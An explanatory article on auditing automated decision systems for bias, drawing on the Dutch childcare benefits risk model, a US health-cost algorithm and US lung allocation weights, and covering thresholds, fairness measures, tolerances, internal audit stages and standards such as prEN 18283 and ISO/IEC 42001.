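# Auditing automated decisions: detecting bias and checking outcomes against an organisation's values

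## What an audit of automated decisions is

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation makes or influences a decision about a person. This definition covers both a program that rejects a loan application with no employee involved and one that only selects which files a caseworker opens. Employers, lenders, hospitals and welfare agencies all use such systems. An audit is a documented check of an automated decision system, its outcomes or its management against stated criteria.

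An audit's criteria can be ethical principles, the law, or technical benchmarks such as accuracy and robustness, and one audit can combine them, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) separates audits from risk and impact assessments on the grounds that an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. Much published work doesn't meet that standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components work together in larger systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over 66% were concepts or proposals.

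The provider, which builds or supplies the software, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions, are often different organisations. A good audit result for the product in general may not apply to a particular use of it. The same risk score does little harm if it only sets the order in which staff read files, but a lot of harm if a high score suspends someone's income. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* therefore recommends auditing one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest, by working out who could be hurt and how, and then monitoring for that harm.

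### From data to a decision

The Dutch tax authorities' "risk classification model" makes a convenient example, because the government has since published how it worked. The authorities ran it every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on applications for childcare and housing benefit, to pick out those most likely to contain mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the childcare side. The developers compared past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect, and the model used several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points. In simplified form, the score of a new application is a weighted sum:

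score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is 1 if the factor applies to the applicant and 0 if not, and each w is the number of points for that factor. An application scored higher the more it resembled those that officials had earlier marked as incorrect. Many newer systems replace the sum with a function too complicated to write on a page, but the result is usually still a number, and someone has to set a rule for acting on it.

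That rule is the threshold, and the data alone can't determine where to set it. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of the applications contain a mistake. With a low threshold, officials might check 200 applications, find 80 of the mistakes and needlessly check 120 people. With a higher one, they might check 80 applications, find 50 mistakes and needlessly check 30 people. The model and the scores are the same in both cases, so choosing between the thresholds is a policy decision about how to trade missed mistakes against needless checks. The Dutch system automatically approved low-scoring applications for childcare benefit and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster but had no information about why the score was high.

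It also matters what a score measures, because even an accurate score can mislead people who think it measures something else. The Dutch model was meant to find applications with a high chance of error, but according to a 2024 parliamentary inquiry, the people using it confused that risk with the risk of fraud.

### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in one direction. If a model estimates a 30% risk for each of 1,000 people and only 200 of them have the outcome, it overstates their risk by ten percentage points, and scoring more people will not make the error average out. Bias often comes from historical records. For example, if inspectors checked some families more closely than others, they will have found more of those families' mistakes, and a model built on their findings will tend to overstate those families' risk relative to everyone else's.

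People also say "bias" when they mean a disparity, a measured difference between groups, such as officials checking 12% of one group and 6% of another. Such a gap need not involve any statistical error. An accurate score can produce it if mistakes really are twice as common in the first group's applications. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a system whose results correlate with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be legitimate to consider. A measured gap can also be due to chance. When auditors split people by race, sex and age together, the groups get small, and Ferrara finds that standard measures then frequently flag differences that are essentially noise.

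A statistic alone does not establish unlawful discrimination, which is a legal conclusion. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, an investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), explains that under Dutch rules a considerable or persistent statistical gap raises a presumption of indirect discrimination. The burden then moves to the organisation to justify its practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim, that the means are suitable and necessary for that aim, and that the harm to the individual is not excessive.

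An audit report is not much use if its only finding is "bias". An engineer may be able to correct a score that runs ten points too high, but recalculating the score will not show whether a gap between groups is justified.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The Dutch model is a clear example, because it used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a risk factor and gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since people's scores depended partly on whether they were Dutch. Amnesty accepts that a state may sometimes consider nationality when deciding who is entitled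 to a benefit, but it objects to using nationality as a ground for suspicion.

Disparate impact arises where a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. In European law, the term is indirect discrimination, and its legal force differs between countries. The same tax authorities had a separate rule, "high benefit, high risk", which selected parents for checks because they received a large childcare benefit. The rule did not mention origin, but the College voor de Rechten van de Mens found that in 2014 it selected parents of foreign origin 5.60 times as often as parents of Dutch origin. This is probably partly because the benefit covered up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income households and a third for high earners, so a rule aimed at large payments tends to select poorer families. The College treated the gap as grounds for a presumption of discrimination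 and left the question of justification to individual cases.

The risk classification model's 2014 ratio was 8.39, which is worse than the neutral rule's, but the comparison suggests that much of the disparity would have remained if the citizenship factor had been deleted. Other variables can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about the removed trait. A government analysis of April 2022 found that another of the model's indicators, tied to applicants' citizen service numbers, also had a discriminatory effect.

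A model can produce equal overall results across groups and still treat their members differently. Ferrara points out that it can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so the effects cancel in the overall figures while individual members of the group are still judged by a different logic from everyone else.

### Who audits, and what they examine

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. In a first-party audit the organisation checks itself, and in a second-party audit it hires a contractor, such as a consulting firm. A third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation and may work without its consent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) counts regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms among the outsiders who already do such audits.

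*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that internal auditors can read documents and data that outsiders never see, but that doubts about their independence remain. SMACTR, an internal audit procedure whose stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, relies on the auditor being able to talk to the engineers and read the design documents. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), by contrast, examined the social network X from outside with only part of the code. Even that much access is unusual, since most outside audits of online platforms have to infer how a system works from its outputs.

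Some writers would not call the outsiders' work auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires formal access to the system. That condition is reasonable for a certificate but seems too narrow for a general definition. It would exclude Amnesty International's study, which used official documents and a regulator's findings to establish a good deal about how the Dutch model worked.

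Audits also differ in what they examine. An auditor of the model inspects its inputs, weights and code, or tests it on prepared cases. An auditor of outcomes checks who received which decision and what happened to them afterwards. An auditor of the management process identifies who approved the system and looks for a document stating its purpose and records of how staff handled complaints. A good result in one kind of audit is only weak evidence of a good result in the others.

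A later Dutch government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), compared how officials handled applications selected by the model with how they handled applications selected in other ways. Staff of the benefits agency did the work, and two outside professors validated it. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for information, officials sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Overall, the agency found no sign that the model's selections led to harsher handling.

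The finding is limited. The agency expressly did not judge whether the model had selected the right people, and its comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable because officials had often not handled those files manually. "No harsher" also means only no harsher than the comparison group. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit of about two thirds of the non-responders in the model's group without sending a reminder, and the comparison group fared worse.

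### What a governance framework adds

A single audit describes a system at the time the auditor examined it. A governance framework is an ongoing arrangement that makes someone responsible for the system, schedules checks, and gives someone the power to change or stop it. The framework also needs an inventory of AI systems. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) observes that an audit must first establish that there is an AI system to examine, which is not always clear from outside.

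A failure of responsibility can be as ordinary as asking for advice too late. The Dutch tax authorities also kept a "black list" of suspected fraudsters, and waited more than a year before asking their internal privacy supervisor for advice about its risks. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a notice from the body that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, reports a €450,000 fine for that delay alone.

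The schedule matters because systems change. The risk classification model was run monthly, 80 times in all, and the weights of its indicators shifted over that period, so a careful check in 2013 would have been little help in judging the selections made in 2018. As for power, *Can AI be Accountable?* holds that accountability must include sanctions. An auditor with no authority can only publish findings and hope that someone else acts. The benefits agency's managers did have the authority to stop the model. It had been idle since November 2019, and they ended it permanently in July 2020 on the grounds that it did not meet the requirements of European data protection law.

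### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and almost every check that might have prevented this was either missing or not binding. Amnesty International found that the tax authorities had not assessed the model's human rights risks before using it. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry added that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any statistical correction for bias. Nor did anyone restrain officials once a parent had been selected. They could reclaim all the benefit a family had received because of a missing signature. If a parent with the fraud label owed more than €3,000, officials presumed, without verification, that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The National Ombudsman criticised the authorities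 in 2017 and recommended compensation, but the advice was not binding and the government ignored it. The Data Protection Authority, which could issue binding decisions, heard from worried parents that same year but did not open its investigation until 2019.

Families lost homes, jobs and marriages, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The regulator fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for discriminatory practices and then €3.7 million for the black list, which held 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The recovery budget is much larger. It was approaching €12 billion in October 2026, when the government had recognised 44,000 parents as victims and hoped to finish by the end of 2027, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The State's liability may still grow.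 Three members of parliament have questioned the government about a November ruling that makes the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The algorithm accounts for only part of the harm. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the government had recognised about 5,500 as victims by January 2024. Officials also ran their own searches, and one fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. An auditor who looked only at the model could have had the citizenship factor removed and left most of the harm in place.

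## Turning an organisation's values into testable requirements

A hospital that promises extra help to "the patients who need it most" has stated a value, but an auditor cannot test software against that phrase. Someone first has to choose a target variable (the quantity the model predicts as its measure of need), a decision threshold (how much predicted need is enough to act on), a fairness measure (the comparison between groups that would show unfairness) and a tolerance (the largest difference the hospital will accept). If managers don't make these decisions, a developer will, perhaps by using whatever is already in the database.

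### Choosing what to predict

The target comes first because every later check depends on it. The standard example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm did not use race as an input and that it predicted each patient's future health care costs, although the programmes were meant for the sickest patients.

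The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They compared the number of active chronic conditions among patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet at a given score, the two groups' later healthcare costs were about the same. The health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White one because of unequal access to care. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have passed it.

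The study's most quoted result is that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got that figure from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The figure measures the size of the problem, and changing the algorithm's target would not necessarily be enough to reach 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's developer then worked with them on national data covering about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had been sicker than White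 patients with the same score, and a target that combined health and cost removed 84% of that excess illness.

A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. It helps to write the target down next to the value it stands for, and then look for groups in which the target measures that value poorly. The Dutch benefits model may have the same problem, since officials' past classifications may not match the mistakes families actually made.

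### Setting the threshold

A threshold follows from a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Suppose that a score is calibrated, meaning that among people given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. Let p be a person's risk, c_FP the cost of acting on someone who turns out not to have the outcome, and c_FN the cost of missing someone who does. Then:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

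expected cost of not acting = p × c_FN

Acting is the better choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second. Rearranging (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN gives the rule:

act when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a clinic judges a missed case to be four times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the harms are 4 and 1, and the risk threshold for following up is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. For a patient with a 30% risk, the expected harm is 0.7 from following up and 1.2 from doing nothing, so the clinic should follow up. A fraud office that thinks a wrongful investigation is as bad as a missed fraud gets a threshold of 0.5, so it should not investigate a claimant with a 30% risk of fraud.

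Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a wrongful investigation. The simple rule assumes that correct decisions have no cost. If every action also has a fixed cost k, in staff time or distress, the threshold rises to (c_FP + k) / (c_FP + c_FN). With costs of 1 and 4 and a k of 0.5, the threshold would be 0.3.

Auditors can also use the formula in reverse when an organisation has set its threshold by capacity, as many do. A threshold t implies that a wrong action is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a missed case. For example, an agency that only has enough staff to check files with a risk above 0.6 is acting as if a needless check were 1.5 times as bad as a missed mistake. Its managers should know this ratio, even though they may be happy to defend it.

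A threshold applies the intended standard only if the score is well calibrated. If a score overstates everyone's risk by ten percentage points, a threshold of 0.2 selects people whose true risk is only 0.1. Acting at that level of risk would be right if a missed case were nine times as bad as a wrong action. If the score overstates only one group's risk, the organisation unintentionally applies a harsher standard to that group.

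### Choosing a fairness measure and a tolerance

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives a hiring example in which 100 candidates wear blue shoes and 100 wear red, and 50 of the blue group and 20 of the red group are qualified. An employer that wants its tool to recommend the same share of each group might have it recommend 30 people from each. To give qualified people in both groups the same chance, it could aim to recommend 80% of them, which means 40 from the blue group and 16 from the red. It could also require that the share of unqualified people who are recommended be the same in both groups, or that a recommendation be equally reliable for both. When the groups differ in how many people are qualified, a tool generally can't meet all four requirements, so the employer has to choose among them.

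The wording of the value often helps with this choice. "Equally qualified people get an equal chance" points to the second option, which compares true positive rates, the share of qualified people in each group whom the tool recommends. This measure relies on records of who is qualified, so it would be a poor fit for an employer that doubts its own records.

Adding a tolerance, the largest gap the organisation will accept, turns a measure into a test that a system can fail. A complete requirement might read: "Among qualified applicants, the recommendation rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points, at 95% confidence, on last year's applications." It should also name the person who will suspend the tool if the tool fails. The organisation has to set the tolerance before testing, because otherwise it can decide that whatever gap it finds is acceptable.

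Testing a tolerance also requires enough data. If one group has 50 qualified candidates, the other has 20, and the true positive rate is 80% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 21 percentage points, which is too wide to test a five-point tolerance. Reducing the margin to five points takes nearly 500 qualified people in each group. If there is an observed gap, it takes more people to show that the system is within tolerance.

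### The "bias profile" in prEN 18283

The European standards bodies are drafting a standard that would make much of this sequence routine. The draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems, according to its entry from the German standards institute, DIN (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Once the EU has published a reference to a standard of this kind, a high-risk system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for uses such as hiring and credit apply from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

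Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, a provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the provider must choose and justify a metric and set its error tolerances before testing. The record of these choices is the "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The provider has to show that the system is acceptable, so a sample too small to settle the question should count against the system.

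This improves on a general promise of fairness, but the draft makes testing mandatory only for the data and the system's output. It merely recommends testing real-world outcomes, which is where the health care algorithm failed. A provider that had chosen cost as its target could test the output against cost and find little wrong. It might find the problem while examining the data, as the draft requires, if it asked what the cost records failed to capture.

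The draft also leaves most of the power with the provider. DIN says the draft's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Napolitano objects that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant cannot find out which fairness objective the provider chose or what gap it considered acceptable. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the standards bodies' role, raises the related problem of legitimacy. Publishing at least the metrics and tolerances would answer part of Napolitano's objection without revealing how the model works.

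### Explicit weights in US lung allocation

Some systems have to balance several values in one score, and the US rules for sharing donated lungs show how this can be done in public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets those rules, used to sort candidates into 36 classes and rank them only within each class. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not rank above a less urgent one at 249, as Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing for the network's board. Since March 2023, each candidate has instead had a score out of 100. Like the Dutch model's score, it is a weighted sum, in this case of nine attributes, each rated from 0 to 100. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient with an urgency rating of 75.608 gets 18.902 points for it.

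The network's lung committee began by estimating how much weight the old rules implicitly gave each factor. Analysts fitted a points system to past rankings and found that proximity to the donor accounted for 81% of the score. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, notes that this figure depends on comparing a candidate next door to the donor with one 4,415 nautical miles away. At more realistic distances, proximity still counted most, but by a much smaller margin.

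The committee then asked the public through an online exercise, in which 196 people compared six attributes in pairs and rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Software turned the 15 comparisons into weights. Hospital professionals made up 44% of participants and patients 31%, and the average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise. Alcorn warned the committee that this was not an opinion survey, and gave a version of the results that counted six demographic groups equally. The table compares those results with the old rules, the adopted weights and the current weights, which come from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

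| Attribute | Old rules (implied) | Public exercise | Adopted for 2023 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Prior living donor | none | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

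The committee departed from the public's answers on prior living donors, giving them less than half the weight participants wanted. It reasoned that such patients are extremely rare and that the urgency rating would already reflect any harm from the donation. Miller and Alcorn justify the two survival weights partly by saying that the community wanted about a quarter of the score for each, which seems inconsistent with the 18% and 19% in the table. Their stronger argument comes from simulations, in which the old rules produced 435 deaths on the waiting list and the adopted weights produced 260. Giving waiting-list survival twice the weight of survival after transplant cut the deaths to 231, but slightly more recipients then died within two years of the operation. The committee preferred equal weights because they gave the best combined survival.

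The rating scales also contain value judgements. For survival after transplant, each extra expected day adds the same number of points, because the committee treated survival as a matter of total benefit. It treated urgency as a matter of equity and used a curve, so losing one day counts for more when a patient has four days left than when they have 100.

### How monitoring found an error for blood type O

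Patients with blood type O can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, who made up half of the donors in the network's calculation. The 2023 score was supposed to compensate these patients, and blood type had a weight of 5%, or 5 points out of 100. But the committee had chosen such a steep rating curve that type O patients got only 9.1% of those points, or 0.455. No patient could get more than that for blood type, so in practice the attribute had less than a tenth of its published weight.

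The committee had considered giving type O patients more priority, but simulations predicted that their transplant rate would rise anyway. It included transplants by blood type in the monitoring plan, and the first report, in July 2023, showed the opposite. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, reports that type O transplants fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after, while transplants for every other blood type rose. Type O patients were about half of the waiting list but received 35.4% of the transplants, down from 45.8%. Analysts looking for the reason found that the simulation had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The live system screened out incompatible donors correctly, so the error was in the evidence used to set the weights.

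The committee kept the 5% weight and changed the curve. The new rating is (25ˣ − 1) / 24, where x is the share of donors incompatible with the patient's blood type, divided by the share incompatible with type O. For type O, x is 1, so the patient gets all 5 points. Type B patients get 2.2382 points and type A patients get 0.3032. Type AB patients get none because they can accept lungs from donors of any blood type. The board approved the change on 22 September 2023 after a two-week public comment period, and OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) gave 27 September as the expected start date.

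In the next three months type O transplants rose by 11.6%, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*. A longer comparison by Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, adjusted for differences between patients and found a 29% rise in the type O transplant rate. It was still the lowest of any blood type, at about half the rate for type A before the correction. They also estimated that if the network had used the new curve from the start, type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 49 fewer, with roughly 105 deaths on the waiting list either way. The correction made access fairer but probably saved no lives overall, so an organisation that cared only about total deaths would have had no reason to make it.

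### Letting stakeholders build the weights

In the lung exercise, people answered questions about attributes in the abstract. Lee and colleagues (2019) went further in *WeBuildAI* by having stakeholders build the decision rule itself. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that serve people in need. Someone must choose the recipient of each donation, weighing travel time against factors such as local poverty and how recently an organisation last received food.

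Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff each built models of their own views. Participants could write a scoring rule themselves, or choose between imaginary recipients, two at a time, and let software learn a model from their choices. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count, a voting method, combines the rankings. In each ranking of n recipients, the first gets n − 1 points, the second n − 2, and the last none. The dispatcher sees a list with the recipients that have the most points at the top.

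The researchers found that participants trusted their models to represent their beliefs, and that the combined rule distributed past donations more equitably than the nonprofit's staff had. Voting on actual cases also has an advantage over averaging weights, because people do not have to know what effect "18% for urgency" would have. But somebody still has to make value judgements when choosing the list of factors and deciding how much each group's vote counts. The study was also small and involved people who broadly shared the nonprofit's aims, so it is weak evidence about a lender and the applicants it rejects, whose interests conflict much more directly.

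### Are principles too vague to guide design?

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt doubts that high-level principles can provide testable requirements. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argues that terms such as fairness are so abstract that people with opposed views can endorse them, which hides their disagreement until someone has to build a system. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but he points out that it has several things AI development largely lacks: a common aim of serving the patient's interest, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability.

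The first part of the objection is right. In France, Facebook's algorithm showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, according to an investigation that Napolitano cites. The French equalities regulator found this discriminatory. Meta replied that the algorithm is meant to reach the people most interested in an advert. The word "fair" does not settle that dispute. Federal rules did not settle the lung weights either. They require policies that promote both patient access and efficient placement, and the committee modelled efficiency weights from 6% to 40% under them.

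Principles can still guide design if someone is obliged to translate them into measures and act on the results. In the lung case, the principle of equitable access led the committee to track transplants by blood type, and a failure was obvious within months. The case is weaker evidence against the rest of Mittelstadt's argument, because transplantation is part of medicine and has the statutes, professional norms and public procedures that he says AI lacks. A company that copies the scoring formula without those institutions should not expect the same result.

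### Who should decide when stakeholders disagree?

When groups disagree about weights, an organisation can run the system with each group's preferred weights and see whether the decisions change. If they don't, it can leave the disagreement unresolved for now. The lung committee did something similar when it compared the weights implied by the old rules, its members' weights and the public's. It planned to concentrate on where they differed (OPTN, 2020).

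The lung network is a less encouraging example, because there the disagreement does change decisions. In October 2025 HRSA reported a rise in lungs going to patients outside the ranked order, which it linked to the 2023 system. Giving efficiency more weight in the score would favour closer patients and simplify placement. According to OPTN (2025), simulations suggested that this would shorten journeys but slightly reduce transplants for children and possibly for the shortest candidates, who are disproportionately women. Twelve members of the lung committee voted to leave the score unchanged while they monitored the trend. When asked for a fallback in case the board insisted on acting, nine chose a 15% weight for efficiency and three abstained.

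The board went ahead with 15% days later under an emergency procedure, so the change took effect before the formal public consultation had finished. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* objected that both the professionals and the patients on the committee had opposed the change. A later study, reported by the trade magazine RT, modelled the new weights and found that 23.9% of candidates ranked in the top ten for a lung dropped out of it. Patients with hard-to-match biology, including those with type O blood, lost the most priority.

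The board was entitled to make this decision. Experts can estimate how many patients a change will delay, but deciding how much delay is worth accepting for a more orderly system is a value judgement that someone accountable has to make. For most automated decisions, this should be the deployer's governing body, acting within the law, because the deployer knows how the system is used and answers for the results. The choice should not fall to the provider's engineers by default. Before deciding, the governing body should hear from the people affected, giving more weight to those who would bear the worst consequences, and it should publish its reasons along with any dissent. It should also state in advance what result would make it reverse the change. A member of the lung committee asked whether the network could reverse the new weights if they harmed a group of patients within two months,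 and was told that it could withdraw or adjust the policy. If the board had set a numerical limit on that harm before the vote, patients could have held it to that limit.

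## How an audit is carried out, from scope to report

An audit begins with an inventory, because an organisation can only audit the systems it knows it has. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation for the British standards body BSI, advises companies to list every AI system with its risk level, intended purpose, data sources and place of use. An auditor will also want to know which decision each system affects, roughly how many people it affects a year, who supplied it and which manager is responsible for it.

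Completing the list is hard because people disagree about what belongs on it. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for a year as it prepared for and went through an AI audit. One manager there insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with long-established statistical techniques, but the company's internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risky systems escape notice. AstraZeneca avoided the problem by listing examples of what systems do. An automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial is in scope, while a statistical test that someone runs during data analysis is not. The effect on people seems the right criterion, since a spreadsheet formula can lead a lender to wrongly refuse someone as easily as a neural network can.

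The next step is to rank the systems. AstraZeneca rated each of its systems low, medium or high risk according to the kinds of harm it could do to people and the company, and how far it made decisions without human judgement. Severity should usually count for more than the number of people affected. A tool for screening reports of child abuse should come before a photo booth that detects smiles, even if the booth serves a hundred times as many people. If the screening tool misses a case, a child may be injured or killed, and a false alarm may separate a family, whereas a missed smile only annoys a customer. Among systems with similar stakes, the number of people affected and the time since the last check can settle the order. A supplier's refusal to explain its product is a reason to move it up the list.

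### The five stages of an internal audit

Both examples come from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the SMACTR procedure. The team, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed ideas from aerospace, medical devices and finance to design an audit that an organisation's own staff carry out before a product launches, when changing or abandoning it is still cheap. They illustrate the procedure with a fictional consultancy that has a client who wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles.

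In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, and compare the product with the organisation's stated principles. They hardly examine the software at this stage. The panel that reviews the product should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

Mapping means finding out who built the system and how its parts fit together. The auditors interview engineers as well as reading documents, because choices that are sensible separately, such as one team's dataset and another's model, can combine badly. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the foreseeable ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. The booth, for example, may not recognise the expressions of some autistic people, or of people whose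 culture expects a straight face in a formal photograph.

During artifact collection, the auditors gather documents and tick them off against a checklist before they start testing. Two of the most useful are the model card, which describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet, which gives the same kind of information about a dataset. According to the booth's datasheet, 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which is an obvious reason to test the booth on older faces. If a document does not exist, the auditors can require the product team to write it, or write it themselves.

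During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, for example by using pictures chosen to confuse the smile detector. They then rate each risk high, medium or low by combining its likelihood, estimated mostly from the tests, with the severity they worked out earlier. In the reflection stage, they compare these results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. For the booth, the plan might be to retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until the customer turns it on. For the child abuse tool, the right decision might be to cancel the project.

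Raji and colleagues specify who prepares most of the documents but not who signs them, so the last column of this table is only a suggestion. The column follows the rule that people should sign for what they know or have the power to decide. An engineer can vouch for a datasheet, but can't accept on an agency's behalf the risk of wrongly separating a family.

| Stage | Main documents | Prepared by | Suggested signatory |
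|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and statement of principles | Product team | Executive responsible for the product |
| Scoping | Ethical review and social impact assessment | Auditors | Lead auditor |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved, interview notes, first failure analysis | Auditors, with the engineers' help | Lead auditor, after interviewees confirm their roles |
| Artifact collection | Model card and datasheet | Product team | Lead engineer |
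| Artifact collection | Checklist | Auditors | Lead auditor |
| Testing | Test results and risk chart | Auditors | Lead auditor |
| Reflection | Plan for fixing problems | Auditors and engineers together | Owner of each action, and the executive who approves launch |
| Reflection | Summary report | Auditors | Lead auditor |

The team also keeps a "design history file", which collects all these documents so that someone can later reconstruct why the organisation made each decision. Such a file would have helped in the Dutch benefits case, where outsiders had to piece together the model's history years later.

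Both clients in the paper are invented, so it shows how such an audit would run but offers no evidence that these audits prevent harm. The paper also warns that an internal audit can turn into reputation management, and it treats such audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

### Turning findings into corrective actions

Suppose the booth's camera responds to 95% of smiling customers under 60 and 83% of older ones. Engineers will immediately ask how close to equal is close enough, as Raji and colleagues point out, so the organisation needs to have set its tolerance already. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the 12-point gap is a failure, and the audit report should record a corrective action that someone can check:

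- **Action:** retrain the model with more photographs of older people.
- **Owner:** the head of product, by name.
- **Deadline:** 31 March.
- **Proof:** the auditors repeat the test on new photographs and find a gap of no more than five points.
- **If the deadline passes:** the operations director switches off the smile trigger, and customers press a button instead.

Only the auditor should be able to close the action, not its owner. The decision should depend on the new test result, since a retrained model may have the same gap or a new one. A lender that repairs its model also has to decide what to do about the people it has already refused. Reopening their applications is a separate action that needs its own owner and deadline.

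The person with the power to halt the system should have nothing to lose by halting it, which rules out a manager with a sales target for the product. Halting it also requires a workable fallback. A benefits agency with no staff to process claims by hand will find reasons to keep a faulty system running, because stopping it would leave people without money. The Dutch risk model was easier to end because it was already idle. If a supplier owns the software, the contract should let the deployer suspend it without penalty.

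### What the management standards ask for

Organisations often run these steps within a management system, which is the set of policies, roles and records they use to control a kind of work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems, and certification firms check organisations against it. Naderi and colleagues summarise it as addressing whether an organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly. The standard covers leadership, planning, staff competence and regular review, and organisations can select many of the detailed controls.

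In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The 2023 version recommends that organisations keep an inventory of AI systems, test for harmful bias and document the results, and have a way to switch off a system that isn't performing as intended. It sets no numerical limit on bias and has no certificate of its own.

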